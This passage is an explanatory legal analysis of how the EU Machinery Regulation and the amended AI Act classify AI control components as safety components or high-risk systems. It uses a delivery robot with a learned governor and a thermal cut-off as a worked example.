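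The Machinery Regulation still sets requirements for a controller outside the safety function. Errors in any control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety limits in a dangerous way, even while the machine is learning. A self-evolving control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. Where possible, users must be able to test the safety functions, and the manufacturer must supply any special equipment needed for the tests. The machine may restart automatically after a stop only if doing so creates no hazard.

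The Machinery Regulation excludes information technology equipment and most household appliances that fall under the EU's electrical or radio equipment laws, so it doesn't cover an ordinary laptop with a learned governor and a thermal cut-off.

The AI Act's definition is broader. As amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it counts a component as a safety component if it performs a safety function *or* if its failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This exemption doesn't mention property, so an optimiser whose failure could destroy only its own chip might be exempt.

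The amended text doesn't specify whether to judge the failure of the robot's governor by assuming that the other safeguards work. If the governor fails, nobody is in danger as long as the cut-off works, but the governor's mistake could start a fire if the cut-off has failed too. Evidence like that in the worked case would support the manufacturer's argument that the governor's failure isn't dangerous, but it might not settle the matter.

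The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) appeared in May, before the amendment. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, reads them as making either a system's purpose or the consequences of its failure sufficient. Another law firm, William Fry, expects most smart-home appliances designed for comfort or efficiency to fall outside the high-risk category, according to its *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*.

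Under the product rules, an AI system that is a safety component is high-risk only if the law also requires a third party to assess the product. For AI in products, the high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2028, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives the same date for the new exemption and its exception.

The 2026 amendment also moved machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the new text, which applies these requirements to AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, so the broader definition will matter for machinery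 too.

The delivery robot would probably fall outside the high-risk category, because its governor performs no safety function and no other entry in Part A seems to cover the robot. If the manufacturer removed the cut-off and relied on a self-evolving governor to prevent fires, the robot would need third-party assessment and the governor would probably become high-risk.
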